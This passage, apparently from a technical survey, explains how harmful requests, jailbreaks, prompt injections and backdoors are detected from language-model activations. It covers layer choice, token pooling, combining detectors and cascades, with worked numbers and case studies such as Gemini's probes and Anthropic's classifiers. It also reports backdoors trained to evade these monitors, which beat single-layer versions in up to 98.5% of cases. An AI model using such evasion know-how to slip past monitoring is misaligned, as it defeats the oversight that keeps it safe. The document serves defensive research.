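A 32-layer model then gives 32 numbers, each an estimate of how unsafe the input looks at that layer. Liang and colleagues trained the classifiers on 100 pairs of safe and unsafe inputs, none of them jailbreaks, and dropped the layers where accuracy was low. Jailbreaks mostly scored as less dangerous than the unsafe inputs but more dangerous than the safe ones.

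The team trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on the vectors from 320 safe inputs. It reconstructs vectors unlike these poorly, so a large error raises an alarm. AUC was at least 0.9997 for five kinds of jailbreak on three models. But the safe training inputs were questions about pictures, while the unsafe inputs were dangerous requests, so the two classes differed in topic as well as danger. Harmless questions about computer security would be a harder test.

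Hollinsworth and colleagues averaged the outputs of one probe per layer. They left out any layer where the probe's training loss was 0.6 or more, because a loss of 0.6 is close to the 0.69 that a probe would get by always answering "50%".

A detector can also measure how the activation vector changes from one layer to the next, δ_l = h_(l+1) − h_l, where h_l is the vector at layer l. An unusual change may indicate that something in the prompt has redirected the model's processing.

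Sparse autoencoders re-express an activation as a long list of features, most of them zero:

a = TopK(ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc))

W_enc, b_enc and b_dec are learned values, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and TopK keeps only the K largest. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026), a study of models that control robots, used 2,048 features and kept 64 per activation. A single feature may correspond to a recognisable pattern, which helps a reviewer understand an alarm. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a classifier that uses such features to detect harmful prompts. Its training set came from 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts, and a penalty pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero. The threshold allowed false alarms on up to 5% of harmless validation prompts. A 5% rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms a day in the running example.

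The last signal is the model's uncertainty about the next token, usually measured as entropy:

H_t = −Σ p_t(v) log₂ p_t(v)

The sum runs over every possible next token v, and p_t(v) is its probability. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1 bit, while a 99% to 1% split gives 0.08 bits. An engineer can make the same calculation at a middle layer by feeding that layer's activations directly into the model's output step.

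A model can write an attack script confidently, so low entropy doesn't mean a reply is safe. *Safety Instincts* (2025) reports lower entropy on the wording of refusals, such as "I cannot", than on the wording of compliance, such as "Certainly". Entropy may therefore be a better indicator of whether the model is refusing than of whether the request is harmful. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) compares a jailbreak with a harmless prompt of similar average entropy. Only the jailbreak's entropy showed a pronounced, steady trend from token to token, so the trend may be more useful than the average.

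Hallucinations are false statements that a model presents as fact. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that the confidence of the model's output detected them as well as or better than activation probes in every model tested above 410 million parameters. The paper recommends using both, since a probe can flag a likely hallucination before the model has written anything.

### Choosing a layer

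At the first layer, a token's vector reflects little more than the token itself. Later layers add information about the passage, and the last few prepare the choice of the next token. An intermediate layer is therefore a natural place to start.

The useful depth varies between models. Liang and colleagues reached more than 90% accuracy by the fourth layer in models that read images and text, compared with about the tenth in typical text-only models. Kramár and colleagues used the layer halfway through Gemini.

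The usual procedure is to train a probe at every layer, compare the probes on validation data, and choose one before looking at the test set. If all 32 layers were equally good and each measured AUC had an independent random error of 0.01, the best one would look about 0.02 better than it really was. In practice the inflation would be smaller, because every probe scores the same cases and the errors are therefore correlated.

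Reading several layers avoids having to choose one but doesn't guarantee a better detector. In *Geometry-Lite* (2026), the best single-layer probe had an AUC of 0.941. Two methods that combined a trained probe at every layer reached 0.954 and 0.955, but a third, which scored each layer from the average activations of the two classes, reached only 0.911. *ForeSight* (2026) reports a larger gain on Llama-3.1-8B in F1, which combines precision and sensitivity. Signals selected across layers scored 73.1, compared with 60.9 for the last layer and 59.9 for the "best" single layer, which was presumably chosen on other data.

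### Different attacks, different depths

The right layer to read also depends on the behaviour. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) looked for jailbreaks, prompt injections and backdoors in four models. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains a model to show when it meets a trigger, such as a particular word.

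Their detector reads the last token of the prompt, before the model starts its reply. At each layer it computes the change δ_l and compares it with the changes on 200 harmless prompts:

s_l = ‖(δ_l − μ_l) / σ_l‖

Here μ_l and σ_l are the mean and standard deviation of each number in δ_l over the harmless prompts, and the double bars denote the length of the resulting vector. Suppose δ_l has only two numbers, with means of 1.0 and 0.2 and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05. A new prompt gives 1.5 and 0.4. The first number is one standard deviation from its mean and the second is four, so the score is √(1² + 4²), or about 4.1. The second number is closer to its mean but contributes much more to the score, because it hardly varies on harmless prompts.

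The detector then combines the layer scores into one distance that accounts for how the scores normally vary together. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, set so that about 10% of the harmless prompts would exceed it. None of these steps requires harmful cases.

Jailbreaks produced their largest anomalies in layers 0 to 5, prompt injections in layers 9 to 25, and backdoors mostly in the later part of the network. The best layer for detecting backdoors varied with the model. Min and colleagues paired seven ways of planting a backdoor with two target behaviours, which gave 14 combinations per model. The table shows the average AUC of individual layers in each third of the network, and the number of combinations whose best layer was in that third.

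| Model | First third | Middle third | Last third | Best layer in first / middle / last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B (32 layers) | 0.675 | 0.807 | 0.821 | 3 / 7 / 4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (28 layers) | 0.605 | 0.794 | 0.892 | 0 / 5 / 9 |
| Gemma-2-9B (42 layers) | 0.518 | 0.827 | 0.955 | 0 / 3 / 11 |
| Qwen2.5-14B (48 layers) | 0.580 | 0.722 | 0.872 | 0 / 4 / 10 |

A developer who placed a detector early in Gemma-2 because jailbreaks appeared there would detect backdoors hardly better than chance.

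Min and colleagues call the evidence for the three depths preliminary. They tested four models of at most 14 billion parameters and mostly used one benchmark for each threat. They attribute the early jailbreak signal to unusual patterns of tokens, so a jailbreak in ordinary prose might not produce a signal at the same depth. The detector flagged only 27% of plainly worded harmful requests on Llama-3, compared with 92% on Qwen2.5-14B, so on Llama-3 it seems to respond more to the way a request is disguised than to its harmful content.

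The false-alarm rate is the main practical obstacle. The detector flagged every prompt injection that carried a text instruction and 92 to 100% of one well-known family of role-play jailbreaks, but in the backdoor tests it also flagged 12.5 to 15.7% of harmless prompts. If a service had a million conversations a day and 100 were harmful, a 15% false-alarm rate would produce about 150,000 false alarms. Even if the detector caught all 100, fewer than 0.1% of the flagged conversations would be harmful. The harmless examples must also match the service, because a general set didn't work for email or questions about code.

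Reading all layers made the detector harder to evade. Min and colleagues trained three types of backdoor with a penalty for triggering the detector. Under a moderate penalty, none of them got past the version that read all layers. Under the strongest penalty, one type got through 76.5% of the time and the other two 4% and 16.5%. Against a version that read one fixed layer, the backdoors succeeded 35 to 98.5% of the time.

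### From token scores to one score per conversation

A probe that scores every token of a 1,000-token conversation produces 1,000 logits, z_1 to z_n with n = 1,000. The common ways of pooling them are:

- Last token: z_n.
- Mean: (z_1 + … + z_n) / n.
- Maximum: the largest z_t.
- Moving average: m_t = αz_t + (1 − α)m_(t−1), starting from m_0 = 0. The conversation's score is the largest m_t. With α = 0.5, each new token counts for half.
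- Attention weighting: Σ a_t v_t, where v_t = v · x_t is the token's score and a_t = exp(q · x_t) / Σ_j exp(q · x_j) is its weight. Training sets both v and q, so the probe learns which tokens should count most.
- Maximum of rolling means: the largest value of (z_(t−w+1) + … + z_t) / w, the average over a window of w consecutive tokens.

Suppose a harmful conversation has 1,000 tokens. Ten consecutive tokens score 5 and the other 990 score −1. A harmless conversation of the same length has one token that scores 6, perhaps the word "exploit", and 999 that score −1. The alarm threshold is 3. Suppose also that attention weighting gives each high-scoring token about 55 times the weight of a low-scoring one.

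| Pooling | Harmful conversation | Harmless conversation | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.94 | −0.99 | Neither |
| Maximum | 5 | 6 | Both |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 4.99 | 2.5 | Harmful only |
| Attention weighting | 1.13 | −0.64 | Neither |
| Maximum of rolling means, w = 10 | 5 | −0.3 | Harmful only |

The harmful passage has almost no effect on the mean token score. Lowering the threshold wouldn't help much, since a harmless conversation whose tokens all scored −0.9 would rank above the harmful one. Using the maximum score has the opposite fault, because one misleading word can outscore a whole harmful passage.

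With a threshold of 0, attention weighting would separate these two conversations. But if both were 100,000 tokens long, with the same high-scoring tokens, their scores would be −0.97 and −1.00, both below the threshold. The weights have to add up to 1, so enough ordinary tokens will outweigh any high-scoring passage.

The maximum also becomes less reliable with length, because each additional harmless token is another chance for a misleading spike. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of producing one, the chance of at least one spike would be 0.1% in a 1,000-token conversation and 59% in a 900,000-token prompt. Rolling means reduce the problem because several neighbouring tokens have to score high together, but they can miss harm spread thinly over many turns.

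Reading only the last token avoids pooling, since its vector already carries information about the text before it. This can work well on short texts. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* used texts of at most 512 tokens, and the last token gave an average AUC of 0.952, compared with 0.932 for the mean over the response, 0.885 for the maximum and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens. Hollinsworth and colleagues also read the last token. For their follow-up questions about honesty, they scored the conversation once with the answer "Yes." and once with "No.", and used the difference. Any part of the score that came only from the conversation's topic would largely cancel out.

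In longer texts, the last token may not retain enough information. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains that each vector holds a compressed and filtered version of what came before, so pooling can recover information that no single token keeps. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) tested pooling on hallucinations in long answers. Max-pooling had the highest average AUC in all six conditions, and on one model its lead over mean-pooling grew from 8.1 points at 256 tokens to 12.1 at 1,024. Scoring each token also allows heat maps, as *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) notes, and these can show a reviewer the passage that triggered an alarm.

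To reduce the effect of a single misleading word, He and colleagues averaged logits over windows of 16 tokens, then took the mean of the eight highest window scores. During training, they also penalised uneven window scores in harmless conversations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, sensitivity was about 36% higher than with earlier probes of this kind. The gain was much smaller on a general set of high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the weapons data. Because neighbouring windows overlap, eight of them can cover as few as 23 tokens, so the method requires a sustained passage but not evidence from separate parts of the conversation.

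### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

The fullest published comparison of pooling methods comes from Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose detectors for cyberattack requests appeared in earlier sections. They tested each detector on nine data sets. Four contained harmless prompts: ordinary short prompts, difficult control prompts written by experts, multi-turn conversations about security, and coding requests buried in software code, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The other five contained attacks: short requests, conversations that gradually became malicious, requests hidden in long code, known jailbreaks, and requests rewritten as stories.

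The main training mixture contained 3,175 prompts. Only 41 were multi-turn attacks, and none were long. The tests on long prompts therefore measured how well a probe trained on short text transferred to long text. The researchers excluded 1,711 of the 2,147 long attack prompts because they repeated requests from the training data.

To compare detectors with one number, they weighted the errors. False alarms on ordinary traffic counted 50, missed attacks 5, and false alarms on hard controls 2. The published totals match this formula:

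weighted error = (50A + 5M + 2H) / 57

A is the average false-alarm rate on the two ordinary sets, M the average share of attacks missed across the five attack sets, and H the average false-alarm rate on the two sets of hard controls. For the probe the researchers selected, these were about 1%, 16.5% and 9.1%, which gives a weighted error of 2.6%. A one-point rise in A raises the weighted error as much as a ten-point rise in M. The weights reflect how rare attacks are, but they also mean that a probe can miss many attacks and still have a low weighted error. A linear probe with mean pooling missed 59% of attacks on average, but its weighted error was only 6.2%.

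| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Sum of 20 maxima | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Selected probe | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
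| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The first two rows isolate the effect of pooling. Both use a linear probe trained with a mean, but the second takes a moving average at test time. The share of long attacks missed fell from 99% to under 2%, so the token scores had contained the signal and the mean had diluted it. However, false alarms rose to more than one in eight long harmless prompts.

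One probe took the highest token score from each of 20 learned scoring directions, known as heads, and added them up. It caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Over 900,000 tokens, the 20 maxima are likely to add up to a high total even when the prompt is harmless.

The selected probe combines attention weighting with rolling means. Each of its ten heads computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens:

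v̄_t = Σ a_j v_j / Σ a_j, with j running from t − 9 to t

The head's score is the largest v̄_t. Tokens outside a window don't affect its average, and a single token dominates that average only if it has most of the window's attention weight. An attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

The linear probes may have been weaker than necessary. On 12 public data sets, the team's linear probe had a median AUC of 0.814, compared with 0.944 for a simple linear method in earlier work. The researchers attribute the gap to training settings tuned for larger probes. This makes the comparison between linear and attention probes less reliable, but it wouldn't explain why the moving average recovered the long attacks.

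The ranking also depends on the error weights. When missed attacks had a weight of 1 instead of 5, the selected probe's weighted error was 0.88%, compared with 1.32% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the probe missed 70% of the attacks rewritten as stories.

Training starts from random weights, so each run gives a slightly different probe. The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points, or seeds, and kept the one with the lowest validation error. This lowered the weighted test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with the median seed, though the median improvement was only 0.3 points. Changing the design mattered far more, since with median seeds the error was 6.4% for the mean-pooled linear probe and 2.5% for the best design.

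Finally, the researchers combined the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe decided the cases with very high or very low scores and passed the rest to the language model. Passing on about 8% of cases gave a lower weighted error than either detector alone, although an appendix gives the share as about 3%. The error bars are wide, and the researchers compared thresholds on the test data, which may make the result look better than it is. At 8%, the language model would read 80,000 of a million daily conversations. Real traffic probably contains fewer borderline cases than these test sets, so the actual number could be much lower.

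## Combining several signals into one decision

A developer may have several scores for the same conversation, such as one from a probe at each of a few layers, one from the entropy of the reply, and one from a language model that reads the transcript. The system still has to make a single decision about whether to raise an alarm. Combining the scores helps a great deal unless they are wrong about the same conversations, in which case it hardly helps at all.

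### Joining, adding and stacking

The most direct method is to concatenate the signals into one long vector and train a single classifier on it. Cunningham and colleagues did this with activations from every layer. The classifier can then use relationships between signals, such as a difference between two layers. Because every number gets its own weight, this method needs the most labelled cases. The developer also has to put the signals on a common scale, because a signal with small raw values needs a large weight to have any effect, and training usually penalises large weights.

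A weighted sum keeps the detectors separate and adds their logits:

z = αz₁ + (1 − α)z₂

The developer has to choose only one number, α, and can replace either detector without retraining the other. Adding logits makes more sense than adding probabilities because a logit is the logarithm of the odds and Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so independent pieces of evidence add up on the logit scale. Averaging probabilities would also hide most of the difference between scores of 0.999 and 0.999999, which may matter at a very low false-alarm rate. But if the two signals overlap, adding their logits counts some of the evidence twice.

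With more than two detectors, a developer can train a second classifier on their scores, a method known as stacking. The scores must be out-of-fold, meaning that each comes from a detector that was not trained on the case it is scoring. The developer divides the training cases into five groups, keeping all versions of a request in the same group, then trains each detector on four groups and scores the fifth. After five rounds, each holding out a different group, every case has an out-of-fold score from every detector, and the developer can fit a small logistic regression to weight the scores. The developer then retrains the original detectors on all the training cases.

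Without this step, the second classifier would give the most weight to whichever detector had memorised the most training cases. A probe with 100,000 weights can separate 1,000 training cases perfectly and still be mediocre on new ones. If the second classifier were fitted to the probe's perfect training scores, it would give no weight to a text monitor that works better on new cases.

### Alarms from any signal, or only from both

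The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if any detector does. It needs no training and catches cases that only one detector flags. But the false alarms accumulate. If k detectors each have a false-alarm rate f, and their false alarms are independent, the combined rate is 1 − (1 − f)^k. Five detectors at 1% give 4.9%, or about 49,000 false alarms a day in the running example instead of 10,000. Twenty detectors give 18%. Overlap between the false alarms lowers the total, but never below the rate of the worst detector.

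Requiring two detectors to agree has the opposite effect. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives formulas for combining tests whose results are related. In terms of false-alarm rates they become:

both raise an alarm: f₁f₂ + c

either raises an alarm: f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ − c

Here c is the covariance of the two alarms on control cases, and it is zero if the alarms are independent. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* expresses the same dependence as a correlation between the two yes-or-no results.

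Suppose two detectors each have the running example's 95% sensitivity and 1% false-alarm rate. If they were independent, both would raise an alarm on 90% of harmful cases and 0.01% of controls, so flagging only the cases where both do would raise precision from 0.94% to 47%. If their false alarms had a correlation of 0.1, the combined false-alarm rate would be 0.109% and precision about 8%. Separate reports on the two detectors would not show this difference. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that medical analyses commonly assume independence, and that manufacturers typically do not report how their tests depend on one another.

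*From Correlation to Cause* (2026) combined a monitor based on sparse-autoencoder features with a hand-written rule on a simple grammatical task, identifying which of two people named in a sentence is the indirect object. Requiring both detectors to raise an alarm helps when their false alarms fall on different cases. Here it eliminated false alarms in every condition tested, because the monitor's false alarms were unrelated to the rule's errors. Accepting an alarm from either detector helps when they miss different cases, but here it was no better than using the monitor alone.

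### How correlation limits the gain

A simple model shows how much a combination can gain. Suppose a signal's scores on controls follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its scores on harmful cases follow the same curve shifted up by d. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x, then:

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(2.33 − d)

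With d = 1.5, the AUC is 0.86 and the sensitivity is only 20%.

Now take two such signals with a correlation of ρ within each class. Averaging them leaves the gap between the class means unchanged, but reduces the random variation to the extent that the two signals vary separately. The gap measured in standard deviations becomes:

d_combined = d × √(2/(1 + ρ))

The table compares this with the two alarm rules, each with its thresholds set for a total false-alarm rate of 1%.

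| Decision | Correlation | Combined d | Sensitivity at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | – | 1.50 | 20% |
| Alarm if either signal is high | 0 | – | 26% |
| Alarm if both signals are high | 0 | – | 34% |
| Average of two signals | 0 | 2.12 | 42% |
| Average of two signals | 0.5 | 1.73 | 28% |
| Average of two signals | 0.8 | 1.58 | 23% |

Averaging beats both rules because it uses how far each score is from its threshold, while the rules use only which side it falls on. When the signals have a correlation of 0.8, most of the gain is lost. Even an unlimited number of signals with that correlation would reach a combined d of only 1.68 and a sensitivity of 26%, less than two independent signals would achieve. Probes on neighbouring layers may well be this correlated.

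*Optimizing the diagnostic power with gastric emptying scintigraphy at multiple time points*, a medical study, describes the same pattern in simulations. Combining measurements improved AUC less as the correlation between them rose, with diminished gains at correlations of 0.7 and above.

The correlation between signals has to be measured within each class. In a test set that is half harmful and half harmless cases, two signals that each have d = 1.5 and are independent within each class would have an overall correlation of 0.36, because both are higher on harmful cases.

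The correlation between signals can also differ between harmful cases and controls, and at low false-alarm rates the correlation on controls matters more. If two signals had a correlation of 0.8 on harmful cases and none on controls, averaging them would give a sensitivity of 44%. With the correlations reversed, sensitivity would be 16%, worse than one signal alone, because the developer has to raise the threshold when both signals are high on the same controls.

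Unequal signals need unequal weights. With the best weights, two signals give:

d_combined² = (d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)

If d₁ = 1.5, d₂ = 0.75 and ρ = 0.5, the combined value is 1.5, the same as d₁, so the weaker signal adds nothing. Averaging the two signals equally would reduce sensitivity from 20% to 15%.

The same formula also shows how a high correlation can help. Suppose the second signal measures only whether the conversation is about computer security. It can't distinguish attackers from defenders, so d₂ = 0, but it has a correlation of 0.8 with the first signal. Subtracting the right multiple of it from the first score would remove the part that comes from the topic, raising d from 1.5 to 2.5 and sensitivity to 57%. A developer who tested each signal separately and discarded those with an AUC of 0.5 would miss this gain.

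Low correlation between detectors is a poor guide to which ones to combine. Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, tested 24 language models as text monitors on computer programs, some of which contained deliberate hidden faults. How closely two monitors agreed on the faulty programs barely predicted the gain from averaging them (rank correlation 0.05). Accurate monitors tended to agree because they found the same faults, while weak monitors disagreed because they made different mistakes. When Jha selected monitors on one set of attacks and tested them on another, the best single monitor scored 0.733 on AUC limited to false-alarm rates up to 10%, compared with 0.723 for the best group of three. The study covers one task and only text monitors, so adding a probe to a language model monitor might still help more than adding another language model.

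### Rules over named concepts

A reviewer who sees a weighted sum of 0.93 learns little about why the alarm went off. Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, built a detector that reports its reasons. It recognises 23 named concepts in a model's activations and applies logical rules to them. The concepts include tasks ("create content"), instructions to the user ("click or enter"), behaviour ("threaten") and topics ("taxation"). The rule for phishing, for example, is:

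create content AND (click or enter OR provide or give OR personal information)

The researchers collected activations for each concept by giving the model short examples and asking it to think about the concept while revising them. They then trained a small network on 300 examples per concept to recognise the concepts from the activations of several layers, five tokens at a time. A concept counts as present if the network detects it anywhere in the conversation. Because rules are built from these concepts, someone can write a new rule from existing concepts without retraining anything. Each alarm includes the rule and the tokens that triggered it.

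The researchers tested nine kinds of misuse on Mistral-7B, an open model, using synthetic conversations. For each kind, they also generated 500 harmless conversations on closely related subjects. AUC was at least 0.98 for every kind of misuse, and the false-alarm rate on the harmless conversations was at most 2% in the main comparison. Performance was nearly the same in Spanish and Mandarin, although the examples were all in English.

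On ordinary conversations, however, GAVEL raised false alarms for 0.8% of those from DialogueSum and 8.8% of those from UltraChat, both public collections. A classifier the team trained directly on the nine kinds of misuse flagged only about 3% of the UltraChat conversations. At GAVEL's 8.8% rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 88,000 false alarms daily.

The form of the rules may explain part of this. A rule can match concepts from anywhere in a conversation, so a long conversation has more chances to satisfy one by coincidence. Some rules are also broad, such as the one for election propaganda, which requires only "create content" and "electoral politics" and could be satisfied by an essay for a politics class. These faults are easy to see and correct, unlike equivalent faults in a probe, which nobody can identify by reading its weights.

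*GateWatch* (2026) found a similar trade-off with logical rules derived from activations. One complete set of rules was 95.5% accurate, compared with 89.4% for a probe on sparse-autoencoder features, but the best ordinary activation probe was more accurate than the rules. GAVEL was still a research project when security researchers presented it at the Black Hat conference in 2026, according to SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals*.

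### Cascades

A cascade saves money by running the expensive detector only on cases that a cheap one has flagged. Medical screening programmes often work this way. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change*, a paper on tropical diseases, explains that the usual order is a highly sensitive test that misses few sick people, followed by a highly specific one that removes the false positives. The sensitive test comes first because the second test can't recover a case that the first one missed.

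Suppose a first stage catches 98% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and a second stage catches 95% of the harmful conversations it receives. With a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, the final number of false alarms depends on what share of the first stage's false alarms the second stage also flags.

| Conversations remaining | Harmful | Control | Share that are harmful |
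|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| After stage one | 98 | 49,995 | 0.2% |
| After stage two, if 1% of false alarms pass | 93 | 500 | 16% |
| After stage two, if 10% of false alarms pass | 93 | 5,000 | 2% |

The more compute-intensive detector runs on about 50,000 conversations instead of a million, and the cascade still catches 93% of the harmful ones. But precision is 16% in one case and 2% in the other.

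Suppose the second stage has a false-alarm rate of 1% on ordinary traffic. The traffic that the first stage passes on contains a much larger share of hard controls, which are more likely to mislead the second stage as well. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* makes the general point that when two tests are related, the second test's sensitivity and specificity depend on the result of the first. In this example, a correlation of only about 0.2 between the two detectors' false alarms is enough to raise the second stage's false-alarm rate from 1% to 10%. A developer could easily expect 16% of the final alarms to be real and find that only 2% are. Developers should therefore measure the second stage on controls that the first stage has flagged.

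In the Gemini cascade described earlier, Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, sending a case to the language model only if its probe score falls between them. A very high score raises an alarm immediately. They first set the thresholds at equal distances on either side of the probe's usual threshold, then found better combinations by choosing the two separately. A cascade of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Beyond a certain point, sending more cases to the language model increased the error because the model overturned correct decisions by the probe.

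Immediate alarms are risky when harm is rare. If 0.1% of controls scored above the upper threshold, they would trigger about 1,000 false alarms a day, no matter how accurate the language model was.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

Cunningham and colleagues combined several of these methods in one detector designed to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its first stage is a linear probe that reads the activations of all layers at every token. During training, the researchers averaged the probe's logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens so that one misleading token couldn't produce a high score. In use, the detector replaces the window with a moving average because a moving average only needs to store one number between tokens.

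They also changed the loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score the text while the model is still writing it. An exchange may begin harmlessly and become harmful later. An ordinary loss would penalise the probe for giving the harmless opening a low score. The researchers instead weighted the error at each token by:

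w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_j exp(z̄_j/τ)

z̄_t is the averaged logit at token t, and τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on high scores. Suppose a harmful exchange has averaged logits of −2, −2 and 3. The last one gets about 98.7% of the weight, so the low scores at the start add almost nothing to the loss. If a harmless exchange had the same logits, the mistaken score of 3 would get that weight, and the loss would be 3.0 instead of the 1.1 that equal weights would give. This weighting suits a detector that runs continuously, since a single high score is enough to stop a reply.

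The researchers tested probes for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4, on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers who had not contributed to the training data. They set each classifier's threshold to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs. With the all-layer probe, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Probes trained without the averaging or the weighted loss did worse. The all-layer probe beat the smaller of two text classifiers and almost matched the larger, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more of the harmless scientific requests used as hard controls, even though the classifiers had equal refusal rates on WildChat.

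Combining the probe's logit with the Haiku classifier's stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone, while combining the two text classifiers brought only a modest gain. Cunningham and colleagues attribute the difference to a lower rank correlation between the probe and the Haiku classifier, meaning that they ordered the same cases less similarly than the two text classifiers did.

The bell-curve model would predict this, but other explanations are possible. The researchers measured the correlation on attempted attacks, but the correlation on controls matters more at low false-alarm rates. The probe was also more accurate than the smaller text classifier, so it might have been the better partner even with the same correlation. And the researchers chose the weight α for each pair on the test set, which makes every combination look somewhat better than it would on new data. That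 bias is probably small for the probe combined with the Haiku classifier, since equal weights did almost as well as the best ones.

In the finished system, the probe sends any exchange that scores above a threshold to the Haiku classifier. The final score uses both:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the final score is −0.25, which would not trigger an alarm with a threshold of 0. If the classifier's logit were −2, the final score would be 0.2, which would trigger one. A rule requiring both logits to be positive would not trigger an alarm in either case.

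Anthropic ran the system in the background on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. For every million exchanges, the probe sent about 55,000 (5.5%) to the classifier, and the system flagged 500 (0.05%) for refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues do not report how many of the refused exchanges were harmful, so the 0.05% refusal rate is roughly an upper limit on the false-alarm rate.

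The paper compares this figure with 0.38% for an earlier published system. It also reports a refusal rate of 0.036% for a cascade of two text classifiers, so adding the probe did not clearly reduce refusals. It did cut computation to about an eighth. There is weaker evidence that the probe made the system harder to defeat. Red-teamers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 against the text-only cascade. If the two systems were equally robust, red-teamers would still have a 48% chance of finding at most one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts.

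### More signals than harmful cases

Each additional signal makes it easier for the classifier to fit coincidences in the training data. Suppose a developer has 20 harmful cases, 1,000 controls and 200 signals that are pure noise. The best of those signals would have an AUC of about 0.68 by luck. A classifier combining all 200 would do much better than that on the training data, but no better than chance on new cases.

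*How to develop a more accurate risk prediction model* describes a common rule of thumb in medicine, which is to have at least ten cases of the disease for every weight in the model. By that rule, 500 harmful cases would support 50 weights. The all-layer probe on Qwen2.5-7B described earlier has 100,352, about 200 for every harmful case. With more weights than training cases, a linear classifier can almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random. Such probes can still work because training can penalise large weights, which the rule of thumb does not account for.

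A second classifier that combines the scores of five detectors has only five weights and a constant, so about 60 harmful cases would be enough if the developer had tried no other signals. Signals that were tried and rejected also count. *Critical Appraisal and Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews of Prediction Modelling Studies*, a checklist for assessing medical prediction models, counts every candidate variable, along with any transformations and interactions examined. A developer who chose the best five of 32 layers would therefore have to count 32 signals, and would need at least 320 harmful cases.

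With fewer cases than that, equal weights are often safer for detectors of similar quality. The study of gastric measurements found that estimates of the best weights varied widely in small samples. Equal weights avoid this problem because they don't have to be estimated.

### Whether internal signals add to a text monitor

Some studies compare the accuracy of probes and text monitors. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), simple probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models, with a mean AUC above 0.91 on unfamiliar data, while using far less compute. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared their probe with several text monitors on the same steps from BashArena, another set of agent tasks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the probe had higher sensitivity than every monitor on every agent.

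These comparisons help a developer who can run only one detector. A developer who already has a good text monitor needs to know how much adding the probe would improve detection. A probe that is less accurate than the monitor can still catch cases the monitor misses, while an equally accurate probe can catch only cases the monitor already catches.

To measure how much the probe adds to the text monitor, the developer keeps the monitor fixed and trains a second classifier on both scores. The developer sets thresholds that give the monitor alone and the combination the same false-alarm rate, and compares their sensitivity on the same test cases. *Biomarker selection for medical diagnosis* develops a formal version of this test, which estimates how much one measurement adds at high specificity when the others are already available.

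Two precautions make it easier to interpret a gain from adding a probe to a text monitor. The text monitor should receive the model's full input, including any hidden instructions from the company running the service. Otherwise the probe may appear useful only because the activations reflect an instruction that the monitor did not receive. The developer should also test a second text monitor of similar accuracy in place of the probe. If the gain is the same, it comes from averaging two detectors rather than from anything specific to internal signals.

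GAVEL's advantage over GPT-4 depended on the test. When Rozenfeld and colleagues gave GPT-4 a description of each kind of misuse, it did about as well as GAVEL on plainly worded conversations. When they surrounded the harmful content with unrelated text, GPT-4 caught 0% to 55% of cases, depending on the kind of misuse, while GAVEL caught at least 86%. Part of GAVEL's advantage may come from recording any concept that appears anywhere in the conversation, so that extra text can't dilute the evidence. A text monitor that scored each passage separately and kept the highest score would have a similar advantage.

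Even a clear gain from adding a probe to a text monitor would not prove that activations contain information missing from the text. A model computes its activations from the text it has read and written, so a capable enough monitor with the same text and a copy of the model could reproduce them. The gain depends on the text monitor, so developers need to measure it again when they replace that monitor with a better one.

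## Training when harmful cases are few

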